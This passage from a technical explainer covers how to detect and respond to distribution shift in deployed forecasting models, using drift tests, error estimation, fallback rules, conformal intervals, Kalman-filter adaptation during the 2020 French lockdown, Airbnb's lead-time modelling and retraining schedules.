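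When conditions vary over time, the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it reacts slowly to a storm. After 300 ordinary days with an error of 2%, more than 75 storm days at 12% would be needed to lift the average above 4%. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. The guarantee then covers the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that for a test of this type, the expected delay is shorter when the error rises more.

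Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, tried to remove the need for live labels. They train a second model to predict the first model's error from its inputs. On labelled past data, they then choose a cutoff for the predicted error that picks out most of the cases with large actual errors and few others. In live use, the test tracks the share of cases above the cutoff and raises an alarm when it has grown too much. The second model can be quite inaccurate, as long as it usually ranks large errors above small ones.

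The limit on false alarms holds only if low-error cases that the second model wrongly flags do not become more common than they were in the past data. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their experiments. But the assumption does not ensure that the test will detect a harmful shift. For example, if offices close but the inputs stay the same, the second model's predictions will not change.

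In experiments where certain groups were removed from the training data and gradually brought back, the test detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The test was also tried on income models, each trained on one US state's 2014 census data and applied to other states and later years. Only 2% of the alarms were false, but the test caught 48% of harmful shifts. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so many of the missed shifts may have been small.

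### When customers leave and when a data join fails

All of these methods can go wrong if a fault in the data looks like a change in the world. Leest and colleagues studied a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. Suppose recorded listening falls. Users may really be listening less, in which case more of them will probably cancel. Or a join between two databases may have failed, so the software records zero listening for people who listen as much as ever and are no more likely to cancel.

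Leest and colleagues simulated the change in behaviour by including more low-activity users, and the fault by setting activity to zero for a random half of the records. They estimated the model's F1 score in each case. This score combines the share of the model's warnings that are correct with the share of cancellations it catches, and equals 1 for a perfect model. The table shows the average absolute error of the estimates over 30 draws.

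| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When many more users are recorded with zero activity, importance weighting gives more weight to past users who had none. Those past users really had stopped listening, and they often cancelled. The estimate is therefore accurate when current users have also stopped listening, but if a failed join has recorded zeros for active users, the method treats them as if they were about to leave.

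Optimal transport pairs live records with past ones so that the total change in values is as small as possible, then gives the live records the outcomes of their past matches. This suits a failed join, which changes the recorded values but not the outcomes. When users really do listen less, the method wrongly gives them the outcomes of more active users. When both changes happened at once, each method did worse than assuming nothing had changed.

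Their own method reproduces both kinds of change on past data with known outcomes. It has four steps:

1. The engineer uses logs from the data pipeline to measure the fault, such as the share of users for whom the join failed.
2. The engineer introduces the same fault into the past records. If the join now fails for 30% of users, a random 30% of past users lose their activity data.
3. Importance weights adjust the past records to the current mix of users. The engineer calculates them only from data that the fault did not affect, such as country, or activity in records where the join succeeded.
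4. The model makes predictions for the altered records, and the engineer scores these against the known outcomes, using the weights.

Repeating the test without one of the faults gives an estimate of how much its repair would improve the model.

The researchers added faults to real datasets in which the population also changed. The table gives the average error of the estimated F1 score, in hundredths. The TableShift rows are averages over twelve prediction tasks.

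| Data and fault | No change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music service, missing data | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Music service, outdated data | 11.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Music service, changed calculations | 11.3 | 10.2 | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| TableShift, missing data | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| TableShift, changed calculations | 4.5 | 3.7 | 12.3 | 2.7 |
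| Loan default, missing data | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Loan default, changed calculations | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

The combined method was clearly better on the music service and the TableShift tasks. For loan defaults, it best estimated the share of correct predictions, but assuming no change gave slightly better F1 estimates. For the music service with missing data, reproducing both the fault and the population change gave an error of 6.8, compared with 10.2 for the fault alone and 9.5 for the population change alone.

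Leest and colleagues also followed the music service's model over twelve weeks with five added faults. Labels arrived after 37 days. In week 6, the join that supplied user profiles failed for many users, but repairing it would have helped little. The method correctly identified that repairing a changed list of payment types would have helped most. In week 8, the model became much less accurate as the cancellation rate nearly doubled, and the method missed the drop in accuracy. The added faults had not caused the drop, and the researchers could not establish its cause.

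That miss is the most relevant result for disruptions, because the usual records and logs contained too little information about the change. The method's successes also came under favourable conditions. All the faults were simulated, and in the main experiments the researchers assumed that the operator had identified each one correctly. When they introduced four faults at once and hid some from the method, its estimates became less accurate as more faults were hidden. To use the method, a company would need pipelines that record failed joins, the age of each data snapshot and the version of each calculation, and nobody has yet shown how well such logs would capture a real incident.

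### Which disruptions these methods can handle

The estimates are most useful when familiar conditions become more common. If a winter brings thirty freezing mornings instead of ten, and people use electricity as before, data from the ten past mornings is relevant but limited. With good logs, an operator can also account for a known technical fault, such as a phone network failure that stops meter readings from arriving.

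Error is harder to estimate in record cold, because there are no similar past days to reweight and no evidence that the model's confidence is still calibrated. The methods can also fail when every input is familiar, if closures, a new disease or government support for borrowers changes how inputs relate to outcomes. Most of the methods infer the missing outcomes, directly or indirectly, from the old relation, P(Y|X), so they estimate the error the model would have if that relation still held. An ice storm can cause all of these problems at once. A high error estimate is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a low one is weak evidence that the model is still safe to use.

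### Buying a few fast labels

An operator can avoid most of these assumptions by paying to get some labels early. A bank can investigate a random sample of card payments within a day. A streaming service can ask a sample of users whether they plan to cancel, although their answers are only a proxy for whether they later do.

A small sample is enough to detect a large rise in the error rate. If the true rate is 20%, labeling 100 random cases gives an estimate with a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which easily distinguishes it from a normal rate of 5%. The sample has to be random, because if the bank investigates only suspicious payments, it will learn little about the frauds its model scores as low-risk.

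Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many guessed ones. In its simplest form, their estimate is

average error against guessed labels, on unlabelled cases + average of (true error − error against guessed labels), on labelled cases

Suppose a second model guesses the labels of 1,500 cases, and the monitored model disagrees with 5% of the guesses. On another 100 cases with true labels, the monitored model is wrong 12% of the time but disagrees with only 6% of the guesses. Using the guesses therefore understates the error by 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 11%. If the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same live conditions, the corrected estimate is right on average, however poor the guesses are and even if P(Y|X) has changed. Better guesses reduce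 the noise in the estimate, and the full method adjusts how much it relies on them.

In the experiments, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases.

| Task | Error exceeds tolerance | Alarm, true labels only | Alarm, true and guessed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly noisy images | step 600 | about step 800 | about step 760 |
| Questions to a language model | step 280 | about step 530 | about step 500 |

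A monitor without any true labels raised no alarm during the image test. Adding guessed labels shortened the delay by only 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. At one label an hour, a delay of 160 steps is nearly a week. In a disruption, getting 100 labels on the first day would probably help more than making better use of one label an hour.

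Labels that arrive quickly also have to measure the right outcome, and meter readings don't during power cuts. Loan defaults take so long to appear that a lender may have to use missed first payments as an early sign. But when lenders let borrowers postpone payments, as in 2020, that sign can miss many who can't pay.

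## Fallback, retraining and adjustment after an alarm

Once an alarm or an error estimate suggests that a model is failing, the operator must decide what to use instead. The options differ in how much data they need from the disruption. On the first morning of an ice storm, almost no such data exists, so only the options at the top of this table are available.

| Response | Outcomes needed from the disruption | What can go wrong |
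|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | None | The readings were correct |
| Switch to a fallback | None | The fallback is worse than the model |
| Give more weight to similar past days | None | No past day is similar |
| Widen the prediction intervals | A few | The intervals become too wide to use |
| Adapt part of the model | Days to weeks | The model follows noise |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | The disruption ends first |

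### Repairs, fallbacks and human judgement

Repairing faulty data comes first because the other responses to an alarm use the same data. If a weather station is stuck reporting −4 °C, a second model that uses its readings will make the same error, and a retrained model will learn a false relation between temperature and demand.

Logs and neighbouring sensors often show whether a reading is false. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) also suggests fitting a small "shadow" model to recent data and comparing it with the live one. If both forecast badly, the cause may be the inputs, the labels or the software that delivers them. If the shadow model is clearly better, conditions have probably changed and the live model is out of date.

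A fallback is a simpler model, a fixed rule or a human decision that takes over when the operator no longer trusts the main model. ERCOT's staff improvised one during Winter Storm Elliott by switching to the vendors' forecasts.

Human forecasters can use information that none of the model's inputs contain, such as a government order to close offices. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that the models in use in France normally had an error of about 1%. In the first weeks of the March 2020 lockdown, the error rose to around 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts.

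A plausible fallback rule can forecast worse than the unchanged model. Obst and colleagues noticed that the daily demand curve under lockdown resembled a Saturday's, so they tried forecasting every day as if it were a Saturday. In the first month, this rule had an average error of 6.1%, compared with 4.8% for the unchanged model.

### Setting the switching rule in advance

An operator can avoid improvising by testing the fallback beforehand and writing down when to use it. Suppose the fallback for the demand model has an error of 4% on ordinary days and 7% on disruption days (invented figures), against 2% and 12% for the main model. Switching on an ordinary day then costs 2 percentage points of accuracy, and failing to switch on a disruption day costs 5. If p is the chance that today is a disruption day, switching pays when

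p · 5 > (1 − p) · 2

which means when p is above 2/7, or about 29%.

In the earlier drift-monitor example, only about one alarm in six (17%) was real, which is too low a chance to justify switching. Over a year, switching on 18 false alarms would lose 2 points each time, or 36 in total, while switching on three or four disruption days would gain about 18. But if error on disruption days does ten times as much harm, the gain rises to about 180 and the chance needed to justify switching falls to 2/52, or about 4%. The operator should then switch at every alarm, even though most are false.

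Katz derives a similar rule for retraining, which costs roughly the same whether or not anything has changed. The operator should retrain when

probability of a shift > cost of retraining / cost of keeping an outdated model

In his illustration, retraining costs about $1,000 and an outdated model costs $500 a day. Leaving the model outdated for ten days would cost $5,000, so the threshold is 20%. For a three-day storm the threshold is 67%, and for anything shorter than two days retraining is never worthwhile. He recommends doubling and halving the cost estimates to see whether the decision changes, and checking the threshold against known disruptions and quiet periods. The article has no experiments, and the rule's usefulness depends on how well an operator can estimate the probability and the costs.

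Estimates of the errors on disruption days have to come from event hold-outs and constructed scenarios, and the fallback has to be tested on the same ones as the main model. In the cold-weather scenario, the main model's shortfall exceeded the 250 MW reserve at −24.3 °C under the worst assumptions. The operator could therefore decide to change models, or hold more reserve, whenever the forecast temperature is below −24 °C. This rule doesn't require outcome data, so it can take effect before the storm arrives, but it does depend on the scenario's assumptions. If heating demand keeps rising at the old rate, the shortfall never reaches the reserve, and the rule will trigger on days when the main model would have been adequate.

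The rule should also state when to switch back to the main model. If the operator stops using the main model when its daily error exceeds 4% and returns to it as soon as the error drops below 4%, errors of 4.1%, 3.9%, 4.2% and 3.8% will cause a change every day. A lower limit for returning prevents this. For example, the main model could keep running in the background and take over again only after three days with errors below 3%. The wait also allows time for false readings from the storm to drop out of the main model's recent-demand inputs.

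### Giving more weight to similar past days

An operator without outcomes from the current storm may still have a few from earlier storms. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* presents a model, AdaCNP, that looks for them automatically. AdaCNP belongs to a family of neural networks that forecast from past examples, each consisting of a day's inputs and its demand. The standard version weights all examples equally, so one storm day among a hundred past days gets a weight of 1%.

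AdaCNP instead scores how similar each past day's inputs are to those of the day being forecast. A day with score s gets a weight proportional to e^(s/τ), so lowering the "temperature" τ shifts weight toward the most similar days. Suppose the past storm scores 2 and the 99 ordinary days each score 0. The storm's weight is then 7% if τ is 1 and 97% if τ is 0.25. The model recalculates the weights for each forecast, so it can respond to a storm without further training. It outputs a bell curve for each of the next 24 hours.

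The researchers tested it on unusual days in American demand data from PJM and New England. The abstract reports a mean squared error 22% lower than the strongest competitor's, but the detailed results show much smaller gains. The error was 0.95 against 0.99 for PJM, a reduction of 4%, and 0.10 against 0.11 for New England, a reduction of about 9%, or at most 17% allowing for rounding. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so the improvement over equal weighting may be slight.

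AdaCNP's similarity scores use only the inputs, so, like the error estimates in the previous section, they do not account for a closure that is not among those inputs.

### Widening the intervals as outcomes arrive

When the first outcomes arrive, they may be too few to correct the forecast, but they can show that its prediction intervals are too narrow. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, turn this into a simple procedure that works with any forecasting model. Ordinary conformal prediction makes a 90% interval wide enough to cover 90% of past errors. Gibbs and Candès change that percentage after every outcome. They keep a working miss rate a, which starts at the target of 0.10, and update it by

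new a = a + γ · (0.10 − miss)

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. The next interval is wide enough to cover a share 1 − a of past errors.

With a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. Three successive misses therefore take it from 0.10 to 0.055, then 0.01, then −0.035. After the first two misses, the interval widens to cover 94.5% and then 99% of past errors. At a negative rate, it would have to cover more than 100% of them, so the method returns an unbounded interval, which includes every possible outcome and therefore cannot miss. The working rate then rises by 0.005 a step and returns to zero after seven steps.

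The method's guarantee requires no assumption about how the data change. Over T steps, the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most

(0.9 + γ) / (γT)

The proof adds up the updates to the working miss rate. Each miss lowers this rate and each hit raises it, so a long excess of either would drive it out of the range from −γ to 1 + γ, where γ is the step size. It cannot leave that range, because the intervals never miss when the rate is below zero and always miss when it is above one. This limits how far the observed miss rate can be from the target. With a step size of 0.05, the limit is about 0.02 over 1,000 steps but 0.63 over 30, which rules out almost nothing for a storm that yields 30 hourly outcomes.

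A closer calculation gives a stricter limit of 5 misses in 30 steps if the working rate starts at 0.10. But suppose every error in the storm is larger than any on record, and the engineer does not add the new errors to the record. The first three intervals miss and the next seven are unbounded. The working rate is then zero, which makes the interval as wide as the largest past error, so it misses again and nine more unbounded intervals follow. This pattern repeats once more, so by step 30 all five finite intervals have missed and the other 25 are unbounded. Coverage is 83%, close to the target, but none of the intervals helps the engineer decide how many power plants to run.

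Adding each new error to the record helps because it widens the finite intervals to the size of the storm's errors. An operator can also replace the unbounded intervals with finite ones based on the largest error from the scenario tests, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

Gibbs and Candès used a much smaller step of 0.005 in their experiments. An interval then becomes unbounded only after 23 misses in a row, but the method also reacts more slowly, and holding the deviation below 0.02 takes about 9,000 steps. They tested it on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, and it performed well throughout. During the 2008 financial crisis, fixed intervals failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while adaptive ones kept coverage near 90%. But each coverage figure is an average over 500 trading days, about two years, so they don't show how well the intervals covered the worst weeks. In the traffic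 data of Wang and colleagues, a method of this type barely improved coverage when traffic switched between free flow and congestion.

Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adjusts the step size as data arrive, so the engineer does not have to choose between a fast and a stable setting in advance. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists further extensions from 2022 to 2024. It describes the original guarantee as weak because the guarantee holds only on average over the whole stream of data. Intervals that are too wide in stable periods can offset ones that are too narrow during a disruption.

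### Adapting the French load forecast

Wider intervals leave the forecast unchanged. To correct the forecast, Obst and colleagues adapted a model of French electricity demand during the 2020 lockdown. The model adds up the separate effects of variables such as temperature, time of year, type of day, and demand one day and one week earlier. They trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019.

One of their methods multiplies each effect by a factor and updates the factors with a Kalman filter, a standard procedure for tracking a quantity that changes over time. The filter corrects each factor by part of the latest error. In the simplest case, with one factor, that part is

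uncertainty about the factor / (uncertainty about the factor + noise in demand)

with both measured as variances. After years of stable data the uncertainty is small. If it is 1% of the noise and demand suddenly drops by 600 MW, the filter corrects only about 6 MW on the first day. Obst and colleagues therefore raised the uncertainty sharply on the day the lockdown began. If it equals the noise, the filter corrects half the error at once, and the remaining error is 300 MW after one day, 200 after two and 150 after three. Raising it on a false alarm has a cost too, because the filter would also correct for half of an ordinary random miss.

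Another method, fine-tuning, slightly adjusts all the old model's coefficients to fit the new data. The researchers also fine-tuned a similar model on demand in Italy, which had gone into lockdown a week earlier. They scaled the resulting changes to the size of French demand and applied them to the French model. They then combined the forecasts, giving more weight to those that had recently improved the combination. The table shows the average percentage error.

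| Forecast | Before lockdown | 16 March–15 April | 16 April–7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with a break at lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuned on French data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Changes copied from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Combination without Saturday | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
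| Combination with Saturday | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Adaptation cut the first month's error by almost half, but the best forecast's error was still nearly double its level before the lockdown. Errors came close to their old level only in the second period, when behaviour had settled.

The Italian data were most useful when no French data existed. On the first two days, the typical error was 1,984 MW with the Italian changes, 2,674 MW with the Kalman filter and its break, and 3,005 MW with the unchanged model. Later, Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and the Italian changes gave worse forecasts than the unchanged model. A correction taken from another country therefore needs an end date, or a rule for dropping it as local data arrive.

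The Saturday rule had the largest error of any forecast in the table in the first month, but adding it to the combination reduced the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. The other forecasts were mostly too high and the Saturday rule was too low, so their errors partly cancelled. A poor fallback can therefore be worth including in an average if its errors go in the opposite direction to those of the other forecasts.

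These results came under favourable conditions. The researchers used observed temperatures, so their results exclude weather forecast error. The government had also announced the date of the break. An operator who has to infer it from a drift alarm would raise the filter's uncertainty later, and sometimes on the wrong day.

### How Airbnb separated volume from timing

Airbnb had to adapt to a much longer disruption. In *What COVID did to our forecasting models*, Katz describes how the company forecasts revenue, which it earns when guests travel rather than when they book. Before the pandemic, Airbnb forecast the figures for each travel date more or less directly. In 2020, the number of bookings and their lead times (the gap between booking and trip) both changed repeatedly, at different times in different regions, and the models could not separate the two changes.

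Suppose guests book 1,000 nights, 60% of them for the coming month, which makes 600 nights in that month and 400 later. Bookings then halve to 500 nights, and the share for the coming month rises to 80%, which makes 400 nights in that month and 100 later. Near-term nights have fallen by a third and later nights by three quarters, and an analyst could not tell from either figure alone that total bookings fell by half.

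Airbnb therefore began to forecast the number of bookings and the distribution of lead times separately, and to multiply the results. The lead-time forecast is a set of shares that must add up to 100%. Forecasting each share independently can produce totals above 100% or negative shares, so Katz's team used a model that allows only valid sets of shares. With separate forecasts, the team could also see which one was wrong when the combined forecast missed.

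The team first tried to account for the pandemic with dummy variables, which equal 1 during an unusual period and 0 otherwise. These fitted past data well but forecast badly, because each lockdown, reopening and new variant of the virus had a different effect, and a variable for one gives no information about the next.

Katz (2026), in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, a working paper, replaces the dummy variables with a gradual transition. The model learns which lead times gain share and which lose it, how large the change is, and how quickly it happens. In month t the change is

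total change · w(t)

where w(t) follows an S-shaped curve from 0 before the break towards 1. A steep curve represents a sudden change and a shallow one a slow change. Because the curve continues past the latest data, the model can forecast the rest of a transition that is still under way.

Katz tested three versions on lead times in four world regions, forecasting one month ahead from July 2020 to January 2021. Katz measured the error with a metric designed for sets of shares.

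| Model | Error | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 1.209 | 53.6% |
| Sudden step in March 2020 | 0.932 | 66.1% |
| Gradual transition | 0.921 | 79.6% |

The gradual model reduced the error by 24%. Airbnb's post gives this figure under its results table but 31% in its text, and the working paper supports only 24%. The post also reports that the test ran to March 2021 and that the step model's coverage was roughly 71%, but neither detail matches the paper.

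Most of the gain in accuracy came from allowing for any break, since the sudden step alone reduced the error by 23%. The gradual transition mainly improved the intervals. Six months ahead, the step model had a lower error than the gradual model (0.664 against 0.768), but its intervals covered only 56% of outcomes, compared with 75% for the gradual model. This six-month comparison is based on eight forecasts, and all the forecasts in the test come from the same pandemic.

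The test that produced the 79.6% coverage began in July, four months into the crisis, because the gradual model requires several months of data after a shock. Airbnb could not have used the model in March and April 2020, when the uncertainty was greatest. According to Airbnb's post, the company spent the early months of the pandemic trying to understand the disruption before it could model it formally.

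A more flexible model would have needed even more data. Katz tried a version that let every share influence every other, which added 144 parameters. Its error (1.461) and coverage (44.6%) were both worse than those of the model with no break. The Kalman filter in France similarly avoided this problem by adjusting a few factors and leaving the rest of the model fixed.

By late 2021 Airbnb's bookings had largely recovered, but lead times had not returned to their old pattern. In four large US cities, lead times moved partway back and then stayed there through 2022. International guests' lead times remained further from the old pattern than domestic guests'. A company that watched only booking numbers could have concluded that the disruption was over and gone back to its old lead-time model, whose forecasts would have stayed biased.

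The gradual model has the opposite weakness. Its curve can only rise, so it cannot follow a change that later reverses. Stays of 28 nights or more jumped in 2020 and then partly fell back. In a test on lengths of stay, the step model had a lower error than the gradual model (0.212 against 0.247), and both had adequate intervals. In simulations where 80% of a change later reversed, the gradual model's 80% intervals contained the actual value only 73% of the time. Katz recommends the gradual model when reliable intervals matter most and the change is likely to continue in one direction, and the step model when accuracy matters most or the change may reverse.

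### What to do with data from the crisis

After a disruption, the engineer has to decide whether the next training set should include it. Suppose demand on working days is normally 5,000 MW but was 4,400 MW during a two-month lockdown. The engineer retrains a simple model on the past twelve months, using squared error, so it forecasts the average. (These numbers are invented.)

| Treatment of the lockdown data | Next forecast (MW) | If demand returns to 5,000 | If demand stays at 4,400 |
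|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 4,900 | 100 too low | 500 too high |
| Drop | 5,000 | Correct | 600 too high |
| Flag, with the flag off | 5,000 | Correct | 600 too high |
| Flag, with the flag on | 4,400 | 600 too low | Correct |

Keeping the lockdown data without a flag makes the forecast wrong in both cases. The effect also depends on the loss function. A model trained to minimize absolute error forecasts the median, which is still 5,000 MW, so two months of lockdown data would not change its forecast.

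Dropping lockdown data from the training set works if conditions return to normal, but the model then learns nothing for the next lockdown. Flagging the period with a dummy variable preserves that information, but it helps only if somebody sets the flag correctly and the next lockdown has a similar effect. Airbnb's experience with dummy variables shows how easily the effect can differ. A flag is not enough for power cuts and empty shelves, because the recorded values are censored and understate demand.

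When nobody knows whether the earlier conditions will return, the operator can keep running the old model alongside the new one and compare their errors. The French combination did this automatically because it included both the unchanged model and the adapted ones. A company that overwrites its old model during a crisis loses this option and may have to retrain again when the crisis ends.

### How often to retrain

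Many organisations retrain on a schedule, whether or not anything has changed. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested how much this helps. He used ten machine-learning models, each trained on thousands of products at once, and two retail datasets, one with 28,298 daily sales series from Walmart and the other with weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. Over a test year, he retrained the models at frequencies ranging from weekly to never.

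For most models, retraining frequency hardly affected accuracy. Even without retraining, errors were less than 5% higher than with weekly retraining, and on the weekly data, less frequent retraining often improved the forecasts slightly. Prediction intervals needed more frequent updates, but on the daily data, less frequent retraining made them at most 5–6% worse. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%.

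Frequent retraining can make forecasts less stable, so that the forecast for a given week changes with each new version of the model. A stable forecast helps a warehouse that has already ordered stock for that week. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) finds that models trained on many time series can keep both their accuracy and their stability over a wide range of retraining schedules.

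Zanotti attributes these findings to the stable demand in both datasets, which had no strong trends or concept drift. The findings suggest that an operator can save money by retraining less often in calm periods, but they don't show that a model can go without retraining after a lasting shock. He proposes that future systems could retrain when errors exceed a threshold.

In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) argue that retraining whenever a detector finds drift is wasteful, because detectors don't account for the cost of retraining and trigger far too often when it is expensive. Their method chooses the retraining schedule that minimizes the combined cost of errors and retraining. It predicts how accurate the current model and future retrained ones will be, and accounts for the uncertainty in those predictions. It had lower costs than existing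 methods on five real and two artificial datasets.

They also prove a simple limit. If there are T opportunities to retrain, the best schedule uses at most

T − √(c/L)

of them. Here c is the cost of one retraining, as a fraction of the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong, and L is the most that one more period of training data can change the error rate. With twelve monthly opportunities, c at 0.7 and L at half a percentage point, the limit is 0.2, so the company should not retrain at all that year. If a lasting disruption raises L to 10 percentage points, the limit rises to 9. The same company could then have good reason to retrain often, but it would learn the new value of L only after the disruption had begun. The method also needs results from earlier retrainings, typically 10 to 20 at most, and these may not include a disruption.

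### Duties to monitor

The US Federal Reserve told banks in its 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, to keep checking whether changes in their products, clients or market conditions meant that they should adjust, redevelop or replace a model.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Models that assess people's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk, but demand forecasting models may not. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Neither SR 11-7 nor Article 72 sets an error threshold for retraining a model or switching to a fallback.
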